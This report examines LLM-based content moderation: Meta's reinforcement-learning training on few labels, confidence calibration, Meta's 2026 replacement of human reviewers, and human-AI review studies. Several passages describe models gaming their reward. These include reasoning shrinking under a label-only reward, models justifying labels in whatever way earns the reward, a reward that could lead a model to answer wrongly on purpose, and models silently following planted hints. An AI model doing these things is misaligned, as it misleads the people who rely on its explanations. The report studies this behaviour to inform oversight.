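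## How Meta trains models to judge violations from a few hundred expert labels

Kuaishou had thousands of labelled videos to train its moderation model on, but a platform with a new policy has almost none. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) of Meta explain in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that collecting them is slow. The people who write the policy first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Those labels often need several rounds of correction, and each round adds weeks. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

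The Meta team tried to train a model using only the first few hundred expert labels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

### Scoring answers against one another

The team started with two of Alibaba's open Qwen models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each training example:

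1. The model receives a prompt containing instructions, the policy and the post. The prompt can also include the account's name, bio, country, follower count and recent posts.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a label. It does this many times for the same post, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
3. Each answer gets a reward.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

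The reward has four equally weighted parts. An answer earns credit if its label matches the experts', if it follows the required format, if its reasoning is long enough, and if a second language model rates the reasoning well. The second model uses a rubric, a list of criteria such as following the instructions and staying true to the policy.

The formula for comparing answers is

A = (R − μ) / σ

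where R is one answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that post. The table shows four invented answers about a post that the experts labelled as violating, with each part scored from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Label | Format | Length | Reasoning | Reward (R) | Relative score (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Violating", with a careful explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | +1.5 |
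| "Violating", with a one-line explanation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| "Harmless", with a fair explanation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Harmless", rambling and badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −1.3 |

The one-line answer has the right label but scores lower than the third answer, which has the wrong label, because with equal weights a correct label counts no more than a reply of the right length.

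### Fewer labels, but better ones

The team trained a model on 661 examples for one task and 200 for another. Models trained this way often matched or beat models given supervised training on tens of thousands of examples. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce the given answer instead of trying out its own. The tasks came from Meta's production data, but the paper doesn't name them or say that Meta has deployed the resulting models. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had recently begun testing moderation tools built on large language models, but it doesn't identify the tools.

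The comparison with supervised training may make reinforcement learning look more data-efficient than it is. The few hundred examples used for reinforcement learning were of high quality and came from the same kind of sample as the gold set. The paper doesn't say whether this was also true of the tens of thousands used for supervised training, so better labels could explain part of the difference.

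*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports a similar saving at Google Ads and doesn't mention reinforcement learning. A model first labels a large number of ads, for instance as clickbait or not. Experts then label pairs of very similar ads that the model labeled differently, and their answers help train the next version. After five or six rounds, a model trained on a few hundred expert labels agreed with experts more than one trained on about 100,000 crowd labels did. Its kappa with the experts was 0.56 against 0.36 on an easier task, and 0.38 against 0.23 on a harder one. The experts' kappa with one another was about 0.8 on both tasks. A smaller model gained almost nothing. Expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa with one another was above 0.8.

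Reinforcement learning did less well with plentiful but unreliable labels. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), another paper from Meta, used about 120,000 ads, most of them labelled by a larger model that made some mistakes. When the reward depended only on the label, reinforcement learning reached an F1 of 72.4% at recognising legitimate ads, below the 75.3% from supervised training.

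Within Meta's few hundred examples, the choice of examples mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues had a model answer each of 677 examples six times. In 61 cases the six labels were not all the same. Training on only those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677, and both results had an interval of 0.86 to 0.89. Training on the 566 examples that the model always got right gave only 0.79. (The model always got another 76 wrong, which would make 703 examples in total, so at least one of these counts must be a mistake.)

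The formula may explain why disputed examples are so useful. When all the model's answers to a post have the same label, they earn the same credit for it, so that part of the reward can't favour one answer over another. By this reasoning, examples the model always gets wrong should be as unhelpful as those it always gets right. The team says removing the always-wrong examples improved results, but in its own figures F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86. Yang and colleagues, who trained their ad-review model with a similar mixed reward, deliberately collected examples it kept getting wrong.

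Experts had already labelled all 677 examples, so choosing 61 of them saved computing power but not expert time. But disagreement among the model's six answers can be detected without expert labels, so a platform could run the model on unlabelled posts first and send experts only those on which its answers differ, much as Google does.

Another experiment helps explain why so few examples can be enough. On one task, a model gave the right answer 72% of the time after supervised training. When it answered 32 times per post, at least half of its answers were right for 77% of posts. After reinforcement learning, a single answer was right 82% of the time. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by making the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce. If so, a few hundred examples may do little for a model that lacks the knowledge needed to judge a post, such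 as the meaning of a local slur.

The method uses a lot of computing power to make up for having few labels. On one task, the model caught 18% of violating posts at 90% precision when each training update used 128 samples, and 85% when each used 2,048. A team that tried only 128 samples might have concluded that the method didn't work.

### Reasoning that shrank

The team first tried rewarding the model only for the correct label. During training, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it gave little more than "true" or "false". The reward did nothing to keep the reasoning useful, because moderation has no equivalent of the software that can often check intermediate steps in programming or mathematics.

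As its explanations shrank during training, the model also looked more accurate about the policy than it was. The explanations contained fewer factual errors mainly because they contained fewer statements.

The team added rewards for length and reasoning to fix this. The table shows F1 on one task as it added them, with intervals in brackets.

| Parts of the reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
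| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| All four | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

Rewarding length alone did not improve one model's F1, so longer reasoning was not necessarily better. Adding the rubric helped both models, but the intervals are wide and overlap. Even with all four parts, nearly half the posts the models flagged were harmless. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.88 for Qwen3 8B on the same task in the experiment with 61 examples, and doesn't explain the difference. It is unclear how much the rubric would help a model that already scored that well.

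The paper doesn't give the size of its test sets. If the paper's intervals are 95% confidence intervals, the recall intervals are about as wide as those from a test with only 50 to 100 violating posts. Measuring a recall of 70% to within five percentage points would take about 320 violating posts, more than the 200 examples that were enough to train a model for another task.

Testing could take more of experts' time than training. Ahmed and colleagues trained one version of their system on violations invented by a model instead of any real violating ads. Its F1 on legitimate ads was 78.2%, against 79.3% for the version trained with real violations. But they tested both versions on about 2,000 ads whose labels specialists had corrected. At 300 labels a week, labeling a set that size would take nearly seven weeks.

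### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

Longer reasoning does not necessarily describe accurately how the model reached its label. Liu and colleagues found that models trained only with reinforcement learning tended to stop following the instructions and drift off topic. Models that had supervised training first kept a step-by-step structure, but their explanations contained more claims that the policy didn't support. They produced plausible arguments for the label that would earn the reward, instead of basing the label on the post and the policy.

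The rubric can penalise an explanation that misstates the policy. But the model applying the rubric is given only the text, so it cannot check whether a reason that fits both the post and the policy influenced the decision.

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, researchers have slipped a suggested answer into the question. Models usually adopted the suggestion and then wrote reasoning that led to it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of this work, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and according to one study cited in the review, such tests can exaggerate the problem. Barez and colleagues still consider written reasoning useful for communication and monitoring, but not as proof of how a model reached its answer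 unless someone has tested it separately.

Meta's prompts include account details, so a model might flag a post partly because of the account's country while its explanation mentions only the wording. Reading the explanation would not reveal this, but engineers could test for it by changing only the country in the prompt and seeing whether the label changes.

Explanations for wrong labels can also read well. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated model-written explanations for hate-speech labels in English, French and Greek. When the label was wrong, the explanation scored lower for content but was still acceptably fluent. People can therefore notice such errors, but only if they check what the explanation claims.

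Ahmed and colleagues' partial solution is to have one model describe an ad and the page it links to, and a second model, which sees only the descriptions and the policy, decide whether the ad is misleading. The label can't depend on anything missing from the descriptions, and a person can compare the descriptions with the ad. But the first model is rewarded when the second gets the label right, so it could learn to invent details that lead to the right label. The team proposed an extra reward for accurate descriptions but didn't use it, because the existing training seemed to keep them accurate enough.

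### Confidence scores at the extremes

A platform needs a score to identify uncertain cases for human review. Meta's models produce one automatically because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. The probability of "true" in the final answer can serve as the model's confidence that a post violates the policy.

In Meta's tests, most of these scores were close to 0 or 1. The model's reasoning has usually stated the conclusion before it writes "true" or "false", so the final word is almost certain. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in several models tested on moderation tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning inflated the models' confidence and made it a worse guide to their accuracy.

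The model might judge that a borderline post breaks the rules in six tries out of ten. Each time, it gives a score of 99% or 1%, depending on the conclusion it reaches. A single score makes the post look like an easy case, but the average over many tries is (0.6 × 99%) + (0.4 × 1%), or about 60%, which reflects the model's real uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues therefore tried averaging several answers. On one task, they measured the share of violating posts caught at 90% precision. Averaging four answers raised this share by five percentage points over a single answer produced without randomness. But a single answer produced with randomness raised it by three points, and averaging eight did no better than that single answer. So averaging added at most two points and took several times as much computation.

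Having the model review its first decision before giving a final one appeared to help much more. Between the two decisions, the model answers narrower questions, such as whether the post contains a link. On another task, this raised the share of violating posts caught at 90% precision from 5% to 59%. That measure can jump when many posts have nearly the same score, because any cut-off includes or excludes almost all of them together. Average precision across all cut-offs rose less sharply, from 0.77 to 0.89. The team gave no uncertainty intervals for either result.

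### Training a model to report its doubts

Meta's four-part reward has no term for confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Binary Rewards* how to add one. They have the model state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1, and use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If a model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of post, a label-only reward pays it 0.70 on average however confident it claims to be. Under the new formula it would average 0.40 by claiming to be certain and 0.49 by stating 70%, so it does best by being honest.

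On a set of general-knowledge questions, this method cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as the 63.0% achieved by rewarding only correct answers. Damani and colleagues did not test the method on moderation.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a badly designed reward can lead a model to answer some questions wrongly on purpose. If the confidence term counted twice as much as the correctness term, a model with a 10% chance of being right would earn an average reward of −0.08 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. This is less of a risk with yes-or-no labels, because a model that knew one label was wrong would also know that the other was right.

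Another option, which takes less work, is to rescale the scores after training. *Safety-Flag* found that all six general-purpose models it tested were overconfident. A simple adjustment, fitted separately to each model, shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For the most overconfident model, Llama 3.1 8B, the adjustment would turn a score of 99% into about 62%.

Rescaling makes a model's confidence scores more accurate but leaves the posts in the same order, so it can't help a platform choose which ones people should check. The scores help with that choice only if the model's mistakes are concentrated among its least confident labels. In the *Safety-Flag* test, when the less confident half of each model's labels was set aside for people, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Google's Gemma 2 9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo 2 7B, another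 open model.

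## Meta's replacement of human reviewers in 2026

While its researchers experimented with training methods, Meta was changing its everyday moderation. In May 2025 the radio station WYSU (2025) quoted a report in which Meta said language models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas. In December Meta said a model was better than its automated systems and its reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, and that the company would need less human review over the next few years.

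### The March announcement

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would make less use of outside vendors for moderation. Bloomberg named Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied its reviewers. New AI systems would take over more of the work during the next few years, but only once they had consistently done better than Meta's existing methods. Meta gave several results from early tests:

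- The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
- Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

Only the first result includes an error rate. The second may reflect wider coverage more than better judgement, since human reviewers can catch only the scams that reach their queues. Meta gave no sample sizes for any of the results. It also said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages, but they could still be much less accurate in some languages than in others.

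Meta expected AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and work in areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still write the policies, train and test the models, and make the "most complex, high‑impact decisions". Meta's examples of these decisions were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, and did not include appeals over single posts.

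Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before launch and keeps measuring the model's accuracy afterwards.

### What reporters found

The programme moved faster than the March announcement had suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that Meta would otherwise have sent to people that year. This figure excludes the many decisions that older automated systems already made by themselves. Meta planned to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. According to Xiao Yu's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), the newspaper's sources were four unnamed people, who said the change could save billions of dollars a year.

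heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives more of the Financial Times's findings. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few ways to measure how well the models performed. One insider said the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from other users, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta rejected the criticism.

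Meta also denied that it was trying to save money, and said it wanted to make better use of a fast-improving technology. A model that makes fewer mistakes than a vendor's reviewers and costs much less would appeal to Meta for both reasons.

In August Reuters published *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, an investigation into Meta's wider staffing plans based on internal documents, recordings and interviews with more than 20 people. Under a plan called Project OT, executives had considered cutting many teams by up to 60% and giving much of their work to AI agents. Meta confirmed the figure but said it applied only to scenarios for certain teams, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026). The company cut about 8,000 jobs in May, roughly 10% of its staff, and cancelled the planning for a second round in November.

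Project OT covered the whole company, so its partial cancellation doesn't mean that Meta slowed the change in moderation. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* says, though, that the May cuts included employees from integrity teams, which work on harmful content. Meta described Project OT as partly an effort to cut costs, which makes it more likely that savings also played a part in the moderation programme.

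Reuters also found that as Meta used more AI agents, changes to its internal code rose by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%. In June, hackers got into prominent Instagram accounts by abusing the company's new AI support bot. Meta had announced an AI support assistant alongside the moderation plan in March, partly to help users find out why the company had removed their posts and how to appeal.

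On 25 November the Guardian published Meta employees' accounts of how the change had affected moderation. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their complaints that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder for users to reach somebody who could fix a mistake, even for users who knew someone at Meta.

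Accounts of the Guardian article differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were left with two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some had lost half or two-thirds. Meta has confirmed the programme and the May layoffs, but the claims about the size of individual moderation teams and the frequency of the mistakes come from unnamed employees. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional or politically biased.

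### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta told both newspapers that, on average, its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. The June figures came from preliminary tests carried out since March, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*. In November, Meta attributed the same figures to its "latest tests". The averages would probably have changed as Meta changed models, so the November figures may have been the old ones.

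The figures also depend on what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 posts, of which 1,200 violate a policy. They correctly remove 900 of the violations, miss the other 300, and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A model that finds 10% more violations would correctly remove 990 and miss 210. The table shows how many harmless posts the model would remove under three readings of the claim.

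| Labeller and meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" | Violations removed | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 900 | 300 | 100 |
| Model: 13% fewer wrongful removals | 990 | 210 | 87 |
| Model: wrongful share of removals is 13% lower | 990 | 210 | 94 |
| Model: 13% fewer wrongful removals and misses combined | 990 | 210 | 138 |

If Meta counted missed violations as well as wrongful removals, its claim could be true even if the model removed 38% more harmless posts than people did. Meta referred to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which sounds more like wrongful removals alone, but it has not published a definition with the figures.

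Meta says it tests models against its most experienced reviewers, but it describes the comparison group for its 13% figure only as "humans". The group matters because a model that is 13% better than a vendor's newest recruits could still be worse than a specialist, as OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison suggested.

To compare models with reviewers, someone also had to decide which answers were correct. For its published precision figures, Meta has people relabel posts it has acted on, but it hasn't said whether it used the same procedure for this comparison. Those posts would be a poor test of the second figure because they include none of the violations that everyone missed.

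An average across policies can hide worse results on some of them. Meta reported over 60% fewer mistakes on adult solicitation. If that policy had accounted for a tenth of reviewers' mistakes, a 60% fall there would make up 6 of the 13 percentage points of the overall reduction, and mistakes on all other policies would have fallen by about 8%. If it had accounted for a quarter, mistakes on the other policies would have risen by about 3%. The two results may come from separate tests, so this calculation shows only that worse results on other policies are possible.

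### An average that improves while one language gets worse

The same thing can happen with languages. The next table shows an invented test on 100,000 posts, in which people make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language.

| Language | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70,000 | 7,000 | 5,600 | −20% |
| Spanish | 25,000 | 2,500 | 2,350 | −6% |
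| Amharic | 5,000 | 500 | 750 | +50% |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 | −13% |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall, but 50% more in Amharic. So few posts are in Amharic that the extra mistakes barely affect the total. If the platform used the model for every language because of its better average, Amharic speakers would get worse moderation than before. The platform could instead use the model for English and Spanish and keep its Amharic reviewers.

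To make that choice, the platform would have to notice the problem. A random sample of 2,000 of these posts would include only about 100 in Amharic. People would make about 10 mistakes on them and the model about 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take roughly 700 Amharic posts for each labeller. At that rate, testing one policy in the 80 or so languages that Meta's earlier systems covered would require 56,000 posts with trusted labels, some in languages for which Meta may have few experts.

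An average also treats every mistake as equally serious, so a wrongly removed advert for a bicycle counts as much as a wrongly removed video of an air raid. This was one concern of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that Meta had served poorly. They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that failures in a fast-moving crisis could be disastrous. They asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

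Such results would do more than the 13% figure to settle the dispute with the employees. Their complaint is about nuance and languages other than English, and Levi and colleagues found a similar weakness in the older models they tested on brand safety. An overall average can't refute that complaint, though a few employees' experience isn't enough to establish how common the mistakes are.

### Evidence from outside the tests

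According to Meta's regular reports, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. By the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, respectively. The share of wrongful removals had hardly changed on Facebook, but on Instagram it may have fallen by more than a third, from nearly 13% to about 8%.

These figures are some evidence against the claim that wrongful removals have become much more common overall. They provide little evidence about the language models in particular, because precision also covers removals by older systems and people, and Meta had been adjusting those older systems since January 2025 to make fewer mistakes. The figures are also global averages based on samples in several languages, and Meta says it is still expanding the measure's coverage.

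According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted over 36.5 million mistaken actions on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If a 13% reduction applied to all of them, about 46 million would remain.

Quarterly averages can also hide short periods when more posts are wrongly removed. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

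Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But in March it said its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. If people labelled the earlier sample and a model helped label the later one, some of the fall could come from the change in labelling. Meta could check this by having the model relabel the earlier sample.

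Appeals are another source of evidence. For policies such as hateful conduct, Meta publishes how much removed content users appeal and how much it restores. Meta sometimes restores posts without an appeal, after finding a problem itself, so the amount restored doesn't show how many appeals succeeded.

Suppose Meta wrongly removes 1,000 posts and 20% of the affected users appeal successfully, so it restores 200. A new model then cuts wrongful removals to 870, but appealing becomes harder and only 15% of users succeed, so Meta restores about 130. Restorations have fallen by 35%, but wrongful removals have fallen by only 13%. If employees are right that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed, a drop in restorations would be especially weak evidence of better moderation.

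Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase is consistent with the employees' account, but it may partly reflect more people contacting the group, or political events that led to more takedowns. The totals also don't show which decisions a language model made or how many were wrong. The Oversight Board may be able to find out more, as it has agreed to review, for the first time, Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

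### Models trained on reviewers' past decisions

According to heise online, Meta trained the models that replaced its reviewers partly on decisions that human reviewers had made on past appeals. These decisions are useful examples because a person has taken a second look at a case that Meta may have got wrong the first time. A model trained on them can learn to recognise the harmless posts that earlier systems tended to remove.

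Appeals are not a representative sample of posts, however. They mostly concern removals that users cared enough to contest, so they would probably include few of the violations that Meta wrongly left up. The model will also get few corrections in Amharic if Amharic speakers rarely appeal, perhaps because the process is confusing in their language. And a model that has learned reviewers' mistakes may look accurate if the same reviewers label the test data.

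Past decisions gradually go out of date as slang and policies change. Meta will therefore need new ones, even if its own training research suggests that a few hundred expert labels may be enough for one task. Ekonomichna Pravda reports that people usually handle users' appeals. If Meta used models for most of these too, it would lose a steady supply of fresh human decisions, as well as a check on the models' mistakes. It could replace them by having people review a random sample of the models' decisions, including posts that the models left up. (European law also limits how far platforms can automate appeals.)

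Meta has said that experts will continue to train and evaluate the models and that it plans to strengthen its specialised team. But some of the jobs lost since then were in producing training data. In April, Covalen, a Meta contractor in Dublin, told staff that 720 roles were at risk. The Journal reported that over 500 of these were in AI annotation (labelling or writing examples for models). The rest, at most about 220, were in moderation, quality analysis and management.

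### Less exposure and fewer jobs

Covalen had already announced redundancies in late 2025. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks job losses, links the new cuts to Meta's decision to use fewer outside moderation suppliers. In May, Covalen workers held a one-day strike over redundancy payments and protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters, according to RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university, reports that Meta also ended a major contract in February, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without jobs.

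Reviewing content has seriously harmed moderators. RMIT reports that 140 former moderators at one consultancy had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. A former Facebook moderator described having to watch disturbing videos to the end to find exactly where they broke a policy. A recent Australian study raised doubts about how well blurring images or removing their colour protects reviewers. Platforms have little reason to make a person watch another copy of a beheading video if a model can reliably label it.

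Reviewers' total exposure to graphic content could fall even as each remaining reviewer sees more of it. Suppose 100 reviewers each check 1,000 posts a day, of which 5% are graphic. Each sees 50 graphic posts, and together they see 5,000. A model then takes over most of the work, leaving 20 reviewers who each check 500 harder posts a day, of which 20% are graphic. The total falls to 2,000, but each reviewer now sees 100. This could happen at Meta because it has reserved some of the gravest decisions, such as reports to law enforcement, for people. Those reviewers would need shorter shifts or better psychological support than before.

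The reduction in harm is a strong argument for automating the review of graphic content, but a weaker one for cutting jobs on the same scale. Meta could move some of the reviewers it no longer needs for graphic videos to appeals, or to languages the models handle badly. That would reduce the savings, but it would also give users more of the help that Meta employees say has become harder to get.

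## What human review adds to individual decisions

Meta has reserved a few kinds of decision for people, but a platform could have several reasons to want a person to review an individual case. The person might catch the model's mistake, know something about the post that the model doesn't, give the affected user a hearing, or be accountable for the decision. A more accurate model weakens the first reason, and a model with more information weakens the second. Neither change affects the other two reasons much, because a user can want a hearing even when the original decision was right.

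### YouTube with fewer reviewers in 2020

In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube sent many of its roughly 10,000 reviewers home. Its software was already finding most violations. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software was the first to detect 95% of removed videos. But reviewers normally checked what the software flagged, and they cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

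With fewer people to make these checks, YouTube let the software remove more by itself instead of removing only what reviewers had time to confirm. It knowingly accepted more mistakes, especially on violent extremism and child safety. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the figures before and after the change.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
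| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The overall rise in removals looks smaller compared with the same quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed about 9 million videos (Neowin, 2020).

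The reinstated videos made up about 1.4% of removals, up from 0.7%. The true share of wrongful removals was probably higher, but these figures can't show by how much, because nobody appealed against 97% of the removals.

YouTube issued the heavier penalty, a strike against the whole channel, only if a person had reviewed the video or YouTube was very confident of a violation.

By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). He said people made the more nuanced decisions, especially on hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

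This episode doesn't show how much less accurate the software was than people, because YouTube also lowered its bar for removal when it lost reviewers, and some of the extra mistakes came from the lower bar. The software also predates today's language models, which can apply a written policy and would probably avoid some of those mistakes. But if a language model removed posts without a human check, every false positive would still be a wrongful removal, and the platform would hear about few of them.

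### Google's experiments with models and raters

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested how Google could combine language models with human review. They used 50,000 English comments that Google's raters had already judged, with 10,000 violations of each of four policies and 10,000 comments that broke no rule. With its best prompts, PaLM 2, an older Google model, agreed with the raters on about 91% of comments for hate speech and for violent extremism, 90% for harassment and 98% for election misinformation.

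Half of the comments in each test were violations, compared with about 10% of the user reports in the live queue the team later studied. At its error rates on hate speech, the model would flag 95 of the 100 violations in 1,000 such reports, along with 114 harmless comments.

The team proposed five ways to combine a model with raters and simulated the first four.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What people do | Result |
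|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Clears harmless comments | Review the rest | Cleared 85–99% of harmless comments and passed on 95% of violations |
| Rapid escalation | Acts on the clearest violations | Review the rest | Acted on 49–99.7% of violations at 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | Decides every case | Can handle appeals | Matched raters on 90–98% of comments |
| Validation | Checks a rater's verdict | Vote again if the model disagrees | Disagreed with raters on 7.4% of comments |
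| Assistance | Points out relevant passages | Decide every case | Tested only in the live queue |

When the researchers re-examined 400 of the disagreements, they sided with the model in 34% to 49% of cases, depending on the policy, and with the rater in 43% to 52%. One rater had approved a comment containing "88", a neo-Nazi code. Some of the model's apparent errors were therefore probably rater errors, although the researchers were not trained raters.

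The models also had less context than the raters, who could see the page where each comment had appeared. In a separate check, the researchers could not classify 15% of the supposedly harmless comments without seeing the page. For example, "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" might be a threat or a remark about a video game. The raters' advantage here came from seeing the page, which a platform could also give to a model.

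A human reviewer adds more when they know something that isn't in the prompt, such as what a new insult means in one town. Neumann and colleagues argue that models can draw only on a distorted record of past language. A platform can partly fix this by defining new slang in the prompt, but someone has to notice the slang first.

Google then tried two of the arrangements on a live queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. In a 30-day trial on 2,700 items, the model's verdicts did not affect how reports were handled, but the team calculated that pre-filtering could have removed 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. At those rates, if 1,000 reports included 100 violations, raters would have 585 reports to read and would not see about five of the violations.

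In the other trial, the model highlighted keywords in the reported text and the raters made the decision. Their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, and the time they took did not change significantly. However, the team compared two weeks with highlighting to the two weeks before, and the raters had volunteered, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. The team also warned that a model's help could bias raters towards the model's classification.

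### Do people correct a model or follow it?

A review tool can also show people the model's label, which they often adopt. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Without help, a majority of workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When other workers could see GPT-4's labels, the figure was 81% to 87%. These workers were no faster, but they felt more confident.

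Some of that change may have been improvement, since the task was subjective and the unaided workers often disagreed. But the change also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A platform that builds its gold set by asking people to approve a model's labels could therefore badly overestimate the model's accuracy.

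Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a task closer to moderation. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose which provision of German criminal law each post broke. Some participants saw one suggested provision with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each person who had help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another. The table shows how many chose the right provision.

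| Type of help | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The single suggestion did the most harm when it was wrong but plausible. Seeing both sides protected people much better but took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when the advice was good.

On these figures, a single suggestion produces more correct answers than arguments on both sides if the model is right more than about 86% of the time. But platforms tend to send people the cases where the model is least reliable. If half of its suggestions were wrong, people would choose correctly 66% of the time with a single suggestion and 78% with arguments on both sides.

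A platform can also show reviewers the model's evidence without its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), with people checking facts in AI-written sentences. On sentences where the model was unsure, showing people only its search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when its verdict was right, and did not lower their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right, but when it was wrong, people were significantly less accurate than they were without help.

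The evidence no longer helped when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Showing the raters everything, including the model's confidence, now made them less accurate overall.

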